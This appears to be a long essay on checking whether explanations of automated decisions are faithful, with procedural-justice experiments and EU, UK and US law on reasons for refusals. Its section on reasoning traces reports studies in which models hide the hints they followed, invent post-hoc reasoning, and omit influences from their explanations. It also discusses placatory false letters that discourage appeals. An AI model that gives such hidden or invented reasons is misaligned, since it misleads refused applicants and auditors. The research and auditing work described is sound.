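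Six open models produced 86,784 responses to questions about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions. On average, 40% of the correct answers came with an incomplete or mistaken justification, ranging from 25% for the best model to 77% for the worst. A language model extracted the claims from the justifications, and a program checked them against reference answers. People who reviewed 360 of the labels found that the program had rejected about a fifth of the justifications they considered complete, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

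The researchers then tested whether 17 existing AI graders could tell complete justifications from incomplete ones. Among correct answers, the best grader scored 57.7%, where 50% is guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70% when the set included wrong answers but only 53% without them, apparently because it was mostly detecting wrong answers. This would be a serious weakness in grading refusal letters, because most refusals may well be correct, and a poor explanation is harder to spot when the decision is correct. Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model on examples of complete and incomplete justifications. It scored 69%, but still made many mistakes.

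Specific questions seem to help graders, as when Arunkumar V asked them whether acting on an explanation would work. In the lender's case, a grader could list the facts a letter cites, which is a fairly simple reading task. Tests on the model could then show whether those facts affected the decision.

### Reasoning traces as evidence

Reasoning traces also need such tests, even though the model writes them while working towards the answer. A trace may record the model's deliberation, a little like a judge's notes, but the record can be incomplete. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by planting hints, and found that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often followed a hint without mentioning it in their traces. For some kinds of hint, the models acknowledged it as little as 25% of the time.

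Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared traces with the answers that users see. Twelve open models answered 498 questions that came with misleading hints, and gave the hinted wrong answer 10,506 times. Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint:

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the trace and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the trace | 55.4% |
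| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

When the models followed a professor's opinion, they mentioned it in both the trace and the answer 59% of the time. When the hint was improperly obtained information, they mentioned it only in the trace in 63% of cases. The results also varied by model. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers.

These percentages are rough, because a keyword such as "source" or "pattern" can appear for other reasons and some of the wrong answers may have matched the hint by accident. Young reports that in a related study, changing how acknowledgments were detected shifted the results by up to 30 percentage points. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that models acknowledged social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules, nearly the reverse of Young's keyword results. The large gap between trace and answer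 is more certain than the ranking of the hints.

A model's reasoning trace is better for exposing a bad reason than for confirming a good one. If a lender's model writes "this neighborhood has a lot of defaults" in its trace but only "insufficient income" in its letter to the applicant, an auditor has grounds to ask the lender to explain the difference. But the applicant's address may have affected the decision even if the trace doesn't mention the neighborhood.

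It also matters whether the model uses the reasoning it writes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting the written reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same after a serious mistake, the model probably did not depend on that part. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a model may not need written reasoning for an easy question, so testing it on easy questions provides little evidence about hard ones.

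Other evidence shows that reasoning traces can strongly influence answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' traces. The models' answers changed reliably, but their explanations seldom mentioned the inserted thought, and almost never did if it was extreme. An explanation can thus omit something in the trace that changed the answer. An operator that keeps its traces can check for such omissions, but a person who has only the model's explanation cannot.

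### Looking inside the model

Evidence from a model's internals can contradict its account more directly. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, Young's 2026 paper on models' reasoning, describes work in which Anthropic traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model had been given an answer and made up a plausible chain of reasoning that led to it. The text looked like ordinary reasoning, and only the internal analysis revealed that it was invented. Young also cites Boppana and colleagues, who read models' internal activity during reasoning and found that models often settled on an answer early, then kept writing as if they were still deciding. This resembles a judge who has already reached a decision by hunch and is now writing the opinion.

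To confirm the reason in a letter that cites low income, a researcher would need to find where the model represents the applicant's income, show that altering this representation changes the decision, and rule out other influences. This last step is the hardest, because information in a long file may affect a one-word decision by many routes. The lender would also need access to the model's internals, which most customers of AI companies do not have. Internal evidence could therefore support the claim that income mattered, but for now it is a poor basis for promising an applicant that nothing else did.

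Parcalabescu and Frank propose a partial measure of faithfulness. They use SHAP to estimate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compare the contributions. If "Elm Street" contributes heavily to a refusal but hardly at all to its explanation, the refusal and the explanation probably come from different considerations. The method doesn't require anyone to rewrite the file. But it doesn't assess what the explanation says, so an explanation could depend on the right words and still describe them wrongly.

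### Do these tests measure faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank doubt that any existing test, including their own, measures faithfulness. Most tests change the input and check whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other. They argue that this measures self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could produce its answers and its explanations by separate processes that happen to agree. When they ran several tests on the same 11 open models and the same tasks, the tests gave quite different results, which suggests that they do not all measure the same thing.

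Whether rerunning a system can verify its explanation depends on what the explanation claims. If a lender's letter says "You would have been accepted with an income of $50,000," the right way to check it is to run the application again with that income. But if the letter says "We carefully weighed your income against your rent," it describes how the decision was made, and two outputs consistent with that description do not prove it. A lender that cannot look inside its model should therefore explain its decisions by saying what the system would do if the application were different.

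An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision. Experiments on inputs can establish that a fact in the file made a difference, but this does not by itself show how the model used that fact. In a loan decision, income might have mattered because the model compared it with the size of the loan, or because it took a round figure as a sign of a careless application. A tester can distinguish these possibilities by trying incomes of $29,950 and $30,000, but only after thinking of the second one.

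Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, raise practical objections. The same model may answer the same question differently on two runs. Removing a comma can change a decision, so when two versions of a file lead to different decisions, the cause may be the wording rather than the fact that was changed. A model may also ignore the file and rely on what it learned in training, as when it reports a review's sentiment after someone has deleted every word that expressed it. Deleted or artificial text can make a model behave oddly, and asking for an explanation can affect the decision it is meant to explain.

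Some critics conclude that existing methods do not suit explanations that a model gives of its own decisions. Their objections seem to call for better controls more than for abandoning the tests. The tester can run each file several times to account for random variation. The tester can also rephrase files without changing any facts, measure how much the decisions change, and count only effects larger than that. Replacing a fact with a realistic alternative is safer than leaving it blank. The tester should use exactly the same instructions as the lender, including the request for an explanation. If the model ignores the file, the test is still sound, because a letter that cites facts the model ignored should fail.

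Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge explanations by whether they help people decide and act, and suggest treating them as arguments for a human to assess. This suits an official who reads a model's draft before deciding better than it suits an applicant who has been refused. Herrewijnen and colleagues also accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

### An audit of one lender

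Suppose the lender asks an auditor to check its explanations. If the lender used fixed rules to make its decisions, the auditor could compare each letter with the rule program's complete list of grounds and would need few of these tests. But the lender uses a language model, so the auditor saves a copy of the exact model version and its instructions, then draws 500 refusals at random, along with the letters already sent. The auditor runs the saved model 20 times on each version of a file. A language model lists the facts cited in each letter, and a person checks a sample of the lists.

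| Test | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat each file, then reword it without changing the facts | The decision depends on chance or phrasing | A stable decision may still depend on something improper |
| Keep only the facts that the letter cites | An uncited fact made the difference | An uncited fact may be a further ground for refusal |
| Make the cited facts favorable and keep the rest | Something else is enough for a refusal | One of the cited facts may be padding |
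| Test each cited fact for necessity and sufficiency | The fact may have played no part | Not much about facts the letter omits |
| Swap names, addresses and other suspect facts | The fact influences decisions, and letters may hide it | Factors that nobody suspected |
| Compare letters about matched people from different groups, and from the same group | Some groups get less informative reasons | The reasons may be equally detailed and equally false |
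| Search the traces for reasons missing from the letters | The letter may hide a consideration | Silence in a trace proves little |
| Check the letters against the lender's written criteria | The justification is wrong or incomplete | What produced the decision |

The auditor should do the repeated runs first, because they provide the baseline for judging the other results. Suppose the model refuses a typical file in 19 of 20 runs, and in 18 after the file is reworded. If removing the facts the letter didn't cite reduces the count to 17, the letter probably omitted nothing important, but a drop to 4 means that it did omit something important. The auditor should fix a threshold before seeing the results, because running eight tests on 500 files will produce some alarming numbers by chance.

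Suppose 430 letters pass when the auditor keeps only the cited facts, and 310 of those also pass when the auditor makes the cited facts favorable. The lender then knows that 70 applicants received letters that omitted something decisive, and that another 120 would probably be refused again after doing what their letters implied. It can write to those 190 people, whom it could not have identified from an average score for the model. The auditor could also measure how well the letters help people predict other decisions, using a metric such as Mayne and colleagues' simulatability gain, but that too describes letters in general.

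A sample of 500 files can miss a rare fault. If the red sports car affects one refusal in 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that the sample contains no such case. The lender can reduce this risk by running the two tests of the cited facts on every refusal before it sends the letter, with fewer runs per file. A few dozen runs of a model cost little compared with a wrongly refused loan. Files that fail should go to an official, who can decide them afresh.

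The audit covers only the version the auditor tested. If the lender replaces the model or edits its instructions, the old results no longer apply, even if the new letters look the same.

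## How reasons affect the people who receive them

An auditor can check a lender's letters without meeting the recipients, so an audit does not show how the letters affect them. Lady Justice Falk expected that telling losing parties why they lost would reduce appeals. The broader claim is that people accept an unfavorable decision more readily when they get reasons for it. Psychologists have tested versions of this claim for decades, and have more recently tested them with decisions made by AI.

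### Fair procedures and unwelcome results

Research on procedural justice examines how people judge the way authorities make decisions. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker showed that people care about how an authority reaches a decision as well as about whether they win. Tom Tyler and Allan Lind, whose work shaped the field from the 1980s, argued that people treat a procedure as evidence of where they stand with the authority. People want the authority to be neutral and trustworthy, to treat them with respect, and to let them tell their side of the story.

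*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews evidence from real disputes as well as from laboratories. Litigants in federal courts in nine American states went through arbitration but could reject the result. Their decision to accept an award was more strongly associated with how fair they thought the process was (a coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). Among 996 workers who had lost their jobs, how the employer treated them at the end was a better predictor of whether they sued than how much money they could expect to win. These are correlations, and people who are content with an award may remember the hearing as fairer because of it. However, follow-up interviews with the workers suggested that their treatment influenced the decision to sue.

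Reasons are only one part of fair treatment, but they seem to matter on their own. *To justify or excuse?* (2003), a statistical review of 54 samples, found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and how they responded to it.

### Five versions of a letter

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested whether reasons also help when a machine decides. The study recruited 4,250 people in Germany, who each read descriptions of three applications. An asylum seeker in Cologne wanted to move to a reception center in Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother wanted a bilingual daycare place within walking distance, and a business psychology graduate wanted to study for a master's degree in psychology. Some participants saw decision letters signed by an official, while others saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

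The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised ratings of fairness, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with a letter that gave only the result:

| Kind of reason | What the daycare letter told the mother | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | The authority followed the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| Abstract rule | Places depend on the capacity of the centers a parent selects | +0.34 | +0.48 |
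| Counterfactual | The same rule, and that she could have had an offer if she had considered centers further away | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Causal | The same rule, and that the centers she chose had no free places | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Every kind of reason made decisions seem fairer to participants. Reasons about the individual case helped most, especially for automated decisions. Participants rated human decisions as fairer in every condition, but the gap shrank from more than 0.47 points with general reasons or none to 0.21 with counterfactual reasons and 0.17 with causal ones.

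Henning and Langenbach conclude that individualized reasons effectively closed the gap in two of the three scenarios. This is convincing for the university scenario, where the remaining gap was less than 0.1. In the refugee scenario, the gap was still about 0.2, the same as the overall average, and may have missed statistical significance only because ratings of a single scenario are noisier than an average of three. The gap remained clear in the daycare scenario.

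The daycare letters also show that people do not necessarily prefer the most useful reason. The counterfactual letter told the mother what she could do differently, but participants rated the causal letter as fairer. They may have read the advice as criticism of the mother for being too choosy.

### A hearing before an algorithm

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports American experiments on hearings as well as explanations. Participants read about a man called John Smith who, depending on the version, was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly accurate. The versions also varied in whether John had a hearing and whether the decision was easy to understand or too complex to describe in simple terms.

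The first experiment had 1,710 participants, and the second had 5,086 and used only the bail case. In the second, replacing the human judge with an algorithm lowered the fairness rating by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale. A hearing raised the rating by 0.29 points and an understandable decision raised it by 0.30, and neither helped human judges noticeably more than algorithms. The first experiment produced similar figures.

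An algorithm that held a hearing and gave an understandable decision scored about as well as a human who did neither. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call this "algorithmic offsetting". It could matter where the realistic alternative is an official who decides from the file and explains little. But a human judge who held a hearing and gave an understandable decision would still score higher.

The researchers also asked why participants preferred human judges. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. The judge's understanding of John's perspective accounted for 12%, and John's opportunity to voice his arguments for only 2%. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that the data cannot confirm. If they are roughly right, people would think better of AI judges if they believed them to be accurate, whether or not that belief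 was true.

Participants in these experiments never saw an explanation of John's case. In the "understandable" version, they read only that the decision followed a flowchart, which John or anyone else could use to work out how much each factor had counted. The experiments therefore measured the effect of believing that an explanation was available.

### Trust and the intention to appeal

ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, describes a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a case in which the court had used AI. They told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third no explanation.

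Explanations raised participants' confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and to 4.33 with an explanation of how it had reached the recommendation. Both figures are above the middle of the scale, so participants who received an explanation still leaned towards appealing on average.

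Intending to appeal also differs from appealing, which takes time and often money. In one Californian survey in MacCoun's review, trust in legal authorities was a good predictor of accepting a decision (0.46) but a poor predictor of complying with it (0.12). Evidence from people with a real case at stake is scarce. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI evaluations, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system affected the people whose cases went through them.

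### Reasons with nothing in them

The placebo letter in Henning and Langenbach's experiment told the mother only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, which every authority is supposed to do. It gave her nothing to check or dispute, but participants still thought the decision was fairer than one without reasons. When a human decided on the university application, participants rated the placebo higher than a statement of the admission criteria and about as high as reasons specific to the student. The criteria were long, which may have put participants off.

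The content of the explanation still mattered. Averaged over the three scenarios, the placebo achieved about half of the causal explanation's gain for human decisions and a quarter for automated ones. But a placebo takes almost no effort to write, and Henning and Langenbach point out that public agencies could benefit even from very limited reasons, which are easy to automate. An agency that cared only about its ratings might well offer nothing more than a placebo.

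The Dublin figures raise a similar concern. An account of how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, compared with 0.93 for an account of how it reached the recommendation. Yet a court could print the same description of its software in every letter without helping anyone judge whether their own case had been decided wrongly. According to ResponseSource, feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. A court can convey respect as easily with a false explanation as with a true one, provided nobody discovers that it is false.

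People also respond to token human involvement. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 participants judged decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Human review eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the human barely looked at the case, although among Black liberals it only narrowed the gap. The paper warns of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate.

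Courts were using such effects long before AI. MacCoun describes a settlement conference where the lawyers had agreed on terms, but the plaintiff wanted a judge to hear her, and her lawyer feared she would refuse to settle. The judge staged a hearing just for her. He wore his robe and listened while she gave her account from the witness chair, in a courtroom with no audience. She then accepted the settlement, which may have been a good one, but her testimony had no effect on its terms.

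A fair procedure does not always reassure people. In another study that MacCoun reviews, participants who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent considered a conviction unfair however fair the trial had been. In related experiments, people relied less on signs of fair treatment when they knew how others in the same position had fared. Procedure and tone seem to persuade people most when they have no other way to judge the result. People refused because of a model's score are often in that situation, unless the explanation contains facts they can check.

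### Why acceptance is a poor measure

An authority might want to judge its refusal letters by how many people accept them, since it can easily count appeals. Suppose a housing authority refuses 1,000 families, 200 of them wrongly, and any wrongly refused family that appeals will get its home. The authority tries three kinds of letter:

| Letter | Appeals by the 200 wrongly refused | Appeals by the 800 correctly refused | Families who accept the refusal |
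|---|---|---|---|
| States only the result | 80 | 320 | 60% |
| Is polite and fluent, with nothing to check | 40 | 160 | 80% |
| States the income and assets the authority relied on | 150 | 50 | 80% |

Families accept the fluent letter and the specific letter at the same rate. But the fluent letter discourages every family equally from appealing, so 160 wrongly refused families go without a home, 40 more than if the authority had given no reasons. The specific letter lets families compare the authority's figures with their own bank statements, and only 50 wrongly refused families fail to appeal.

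These numbers are invented, and a real letter might affect the two groups differently. The experiments by Henning and Langenbach and by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cannot show how large the danger is, because they used invented cases and did not vary whether the decision was right or the explanation true. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia acknowledge that an operator could offer "faux explanations" that are "placatory but untrue". An operator that trained a language model to reduce appeals would be rewarding it for writing such letters.

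Acceptance still has some value. A family over the asset limit gains nothing from waiting months for an appeal it will lose, and appeal officers have other cases. A good letter should help such a family see that the refusal was correct.

### Counting the right appeals

A better measure would be whether people contest the wrong decisions but not the correct ones. A simple version is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal minus the share of correctly refused people who appeal. In the example, the specific letter scores 75% minus 6%, or 69 points. The other two letters score zero, because the families who receive them are equally likely to appeal whether or not the authority made a mistake. MacCoun suggests a similar approach for procedures in general, comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it does.

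To calculate this score, the authority needs to know which refusals were wrong, including those that nobody appealed. Independent officials could decide a random sample of the files without seeing the original decisions. The success rate of appeals is not a good substitute. If a letter discouraged everyone except the ten families with the clearest cases, all ten appeals would succeed, but 190 wrong refusals would stand.

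The authority should also ask recipients whether they think the decision was correct and which facts they would dispute. Some people know that a refusal is wrong but lack the time, money or confidence to appeal. Free advice might solve that problem, but a better letter would not.

Researchers could test decision letters in advance. Each participant would play a refused applicant and receive a sheet of personal finances and a letter. The finances would justify the refusal for half the participants but not for the rest. In each group, half the letters would give the system's actual reason for the refusal, and half would give a plausible but false one. The researchers could then see whether true reasons help people spot mistakes, and whether well-written false ones stop them from appealing when they should.

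*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons to let people contest decisions, correcting errors and respecting litigants' dignity. Someone who understands a correct refusal may still want to argue that the rule is unjust, and that appeal would count against the letter in the score. Officials should therefore read a sample of the unsuccessful appeals before blaming the letter for them.

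An unfaithful explanation can also score well. If the model refuses a family because of its surname, but the letter cites assets that really are over the limit, the family will probably check its savings and not appeal. The score counts this as a success, so the authority would still have to test whether its letters give the model's actual reasons.

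## What the law requires explanations of automated decisions to contain

A family given a plausible but false reason for a refusal will probably not appeal, so it matters whether the law entitles them to the true reason. Several laws now require reasons for automated decisions, and much of the litigation over what those reasons must contain concerns credit scores.

### The procedure "actually applied"

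An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK, based on an automated credit assessment by a company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the company had assessed her, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

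Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. They usually also have the right to give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human review it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, because people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

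The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the system used, and a company cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse for not explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. That amounts to reporting a counterfactual test. CK would learn little from it if the test changed one fact at a time and she had been refused on several grounds, each sufficient on its own.

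Because the Court required an explanation of what was "actually applied", Dun & Bradstreet had to say how it produced the assessment that the operator used, and why it differed from the one it sent to CK. The Court would not accept a sound argument for refusing her that was unrelated to the assessment the operator used. Babic and colleagues may be right that morality gives people only a right to a justification, but EU law also entitles them to an account of how the result was produced.

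CK could complain to a data protection authority or go to court, and the GDPR also provides for compensation. According to a summary published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), a court in Bayreuth accepted that compensable harm can include the feeling of powerlessness that opaque automated processing causes. Getting an explanation may still take years. CK won a final ruling in October 2019, but the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce it, decided that the company had already done enough, even though the company had told her nothing new since the ruling.

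### What SCHUFA won and lost

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases about SCHUFA, which, according to vzbv, holds data on about 68 million people. Pfitzer (2026) describes the leading case in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*. SCHUFA had sent a man a table of the scores it had given its customers over the previous year. The table rated each type of data, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history, on a scale from "++" to "–". In scores sent to the same bank, the estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, with no explanation of the difference.

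SCHUFA won all four appeals. The appeal court in Dresden had ordered it to disclose the weights of the most influential criteria and explain how informative the man's score was. The Federal Court set those orders aside and sent the cases back. It held that people can demand an explanation of a score only if the score significantly affected them, meaning that someone else relied heavily on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. This probably excludes the "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only for consumers' own information. The court also found parts of the Dresden order too vague, and held that the GDPR does not entitle people to evidence of a scoring model's scientific reliability.

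But SCHUFA lost most of the argument about what an explanation must contain. If the score did affect the man, a table of ratings was not enough. SCHUFA would have to explain the criteria behind each rating and how it weighed the types of data against each other. It would also have to address obvious puzzles, such as why the scores varied so widely. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the data include people's date of birth, gender and number of addresses, and that the parties disagree about how much each type counts. Someone who had moved often could therefore learn whether this was why they were refused a contract.

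The court also made it easier to prove that a score mattered. A refused customer rarely knows what happened inside the bank. Customers now only have to show that SCHUFA sent a score and that an unfavorable decision followed around that time, whereas six German appeal courts had required more proof. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this.

A case that reached Austria's Supreme Administrative Court in June 2026 shows why such a presumption is useful. A mail-order company decided whether customers could pay by invoice or in instalments. According to the record on gesetzefinden.at (2026), the company could get a credit report from its own group's bureau or an outside one, and it also calculated an internal score. A bad result from any of these could lead to an automatic refusal, and the customer could not tell which one had caused it.

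Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) calls the presumption progressive but criticizes the court for making people wait until they have lost a loan or a home before they can ask how their score works. The consumer whose SCHUFA rating had fallen to "good" for no apparent reason would also have to wait for a refusal. People can still see their stored data and correct mistakes before being refused, but they may not know which mistakes are worth correcting if they cannot find out which data affect their score.

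Germany has since adopted a new scoring provision, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) had objected to a draft that banned the use of address data without exception. Such a ban differs from a duty to explain because it limits what may count as a reason. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from the same date, requires lenders that use automated processing to explain their assessment of a borrower's creditworthiness on request, so the borrower does not have to start with the credit bureau.

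### Can the formula stay secret?

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK anything more. Companies defend this position on several grounds. A scoring model's weights may reflect years of repayment data, and a competitor that learned them could copy the model without doing the same work. The secret also loses its legal protection once it becomes generally known. Borrowers who know the weights might raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Explanations given to individuals could reveal the model if enough people compared them. Checking one person's score may also require other people's scores, which are private.

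Affected people reply that they cannot contest a decision without seeing how it was made. Only the company knows whether what it calls a secret is valuable or just embarrassing. Telling CK which of her data led to the refusal reveals far less than publishing the model would. Some of what companies call gaming, such as paying off debts, is behavior a lender should want. SCHUFA publishes the points its new score assigns for twelve criteria, which suggests that a credit bureau can disclose a good deal and stay in business, but does not prove that a company with a more complicated model could do the same.

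The law used to give companies' trade secrets more protection. German case law from 2014 treated the weights in a score as secret, and an Austrian statute generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice rejected such general exclusions. A company that claims secrecy must now give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Germany's Federal Court likewise refused to let SCHUFA rely on a general claim of secrecy.

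This seems a fair compromise in principle, but it is expensive for a dispute about €10 a month, because the judge may need an expert to understand the model. The person may also lose because of evidence they never saw. The argument for secrecy is weaker than it seems, because the Court does not require companies to hand over the formula. It is harder to say how precisely they must describe the weights. Competitors would learn little from a ranking of data types by importance, but could learn much more from exact percentages. The Dresden court will have to deal with this when it rehears the SCHUFA cases.

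### A right in the AI Act, with an uncertain start

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation, for decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organization using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

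The AI Act's right to an explanation is wider than the GDPR's in one respect, since it also covers decisions that a human makes on the basis of an AI system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. A person who gets no answer can complain to the authority that supervises the system, but the Act itself does not provide compensation.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, the kind Article 86 covers, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products.

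It is less clear whether people can already use Article 86. It is in a different chapter of the Act from the main obligations for high-risk systems, so a refused applicant could argue that its original date still holds. A company could reply that the right makes little sense before the rules for those systems apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records a grace period for the related duty to tell people that such a system is being used on them. Until that duty applies, many people will not know to ask for an explanation. Organizations would be wise to prepare explanations now, since many will have to provide them under the GDPR anyway.

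### Reasons for removing a post

The EU's Digital Services Act contains a more detailed duty. If a hosting service removes someone's post, makes it less visible, stops their payments or suspends their account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms, the service must normally send them a statement of reasons without being asked. One exception is deceptive commercial content posted in bulk.

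The statement must give the facts and circumstances behind the decision and indicate whether the service used automated means to find the content or make the decision. It must also identify the law or contractual term, explain why the content breaks it, and tell the user how to challenge the decision. If a classifier flags a cooking lesson and a video platform removes it under its rule against violence, a notice that the video "violates our community guidelines" would not be enough. The platform would have to identify the rule, explain what in the video broke it, and disclose that a classifier flagged the video.

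A platform's statement of reasons looks a lot like a short judgment, with facts, a rule and an application of the rule. Users of all but the smallest platforms can complain for free to the platform, which may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. They can also go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding, or to court. Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database. Researchers can use it to count how often platforms cite each ground, but they cannot check whether a reason was true, because the database does not contain the posts.

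### The United Kingdom's shorter list

Article 22C of the UK GDPR has been in force since 5 February 2026. It applies when software uses personal data to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. Organizations must have safeguards that give people information about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result.

The wording does not specify what the information must include. A letter that reported the refusal, stated that software had made the decision and gave a telephone number might comply. People also have a separate right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The wording of that right comes from the EU law that the Court of Justice interpreted in CK's case. Because that ruling dates from 2025, British courts do not have to follow it, but they may take it into account.

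People can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, or go to court for an order or compensation. The right to make representations offers more than a typical application form, but it comes after the decision. Article 22C also does not expressly require the human who reconsiders a case to explain why the person's argument failed, something Lady Justice Falk required of judges.

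### Refusing credit in the United States

The American duty is the oldest of these. Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. The notice must include the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender may not give as its only reason that the applicant failed to reach the required score or meet its internal standards.

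The official commentary on Regulation B comes close to requiring that explanations be faithful. The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it "actually considered or scored", and it may not omit any principal reason. It must disclose a factor even when the connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, as with the commentary's example, the age of a car. A lender whose model marked people down for driving a red sports car would therefore have to mention the car if it was a principal reason.

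For scoring systems, the commentary accepts more than one way to select the principal reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 80, and an applicant scores 55:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
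| Income | 20 | 35 | 24 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 18 | 22 |
| Recent payments | 25 | 27 | 26 |

The first method ranks income first, with a gap of 15 points, while the second ranks credit history first, with a gap of 12. Neither method tests whether changing the factors it selects would reverse the decision. If the applicant raised their income score to 35, they would have 70 points and the lender would still refuse them.

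The commentary also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining how it counted, so an applicant might have to guess whether they had lived somewhere too briefly or too long. These brief reasons protect trade secrets well because they reveal factors but not weights. An applicant who doesn't receive proper reasons can sue for actual losses and, in an individual case, up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

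The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, issued two circulars on AI. In the first, in 2022, it took the position that a lender cannot use an algorithm so complex that the lender is unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In the second, in 2023, it warned against choosing the closest reason from a sample form. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so the current status of both circulars needs checking. The requirement to give specific and accurate reasons does not depend on the circulars, because it comes from the Act, Regulation B and the commentary.

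### The duties beside four judicial norms

The following table compares these duties with what courts expect of judges:

| Duty | Answer the person | State the rule | Treat like cases alike | Give the real reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Partly: people can usually contest a decision, but the explanation need not address their arguments | Partly: the principles, but not the full formula | No duty to follow earlier decisions | Yes: the procedure "actually applied" |
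| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Partly: the main elements of the decision | No | Implied, but not spelled out |
| Digital Services Act | Partly: through the complaint procedure | Yes: the legal or contractual ground and why it applies | Partly: platforms must handle complaints without discrimination or arbitrariness | Yes: the facts and circumstances relied on |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Partly: people can make representations | Not specified | No | Not specified |
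| US credit law | No | No: the factors, but not how they count | Partly: it bans discrimination on grounds such as race and sex | Yes: the factors "actually considered or scored" |

The law already requires the real reasons for a decision more often than one might expect. A lender's duty to give them is stricter than a judge's, since an American appeals court can uphold a trial judge's decision on a ground the judge never mentioned. The Digital Services Act has the strongest requirement to state the rule behind a decision, perhaps because platforms already have written terms to cite.

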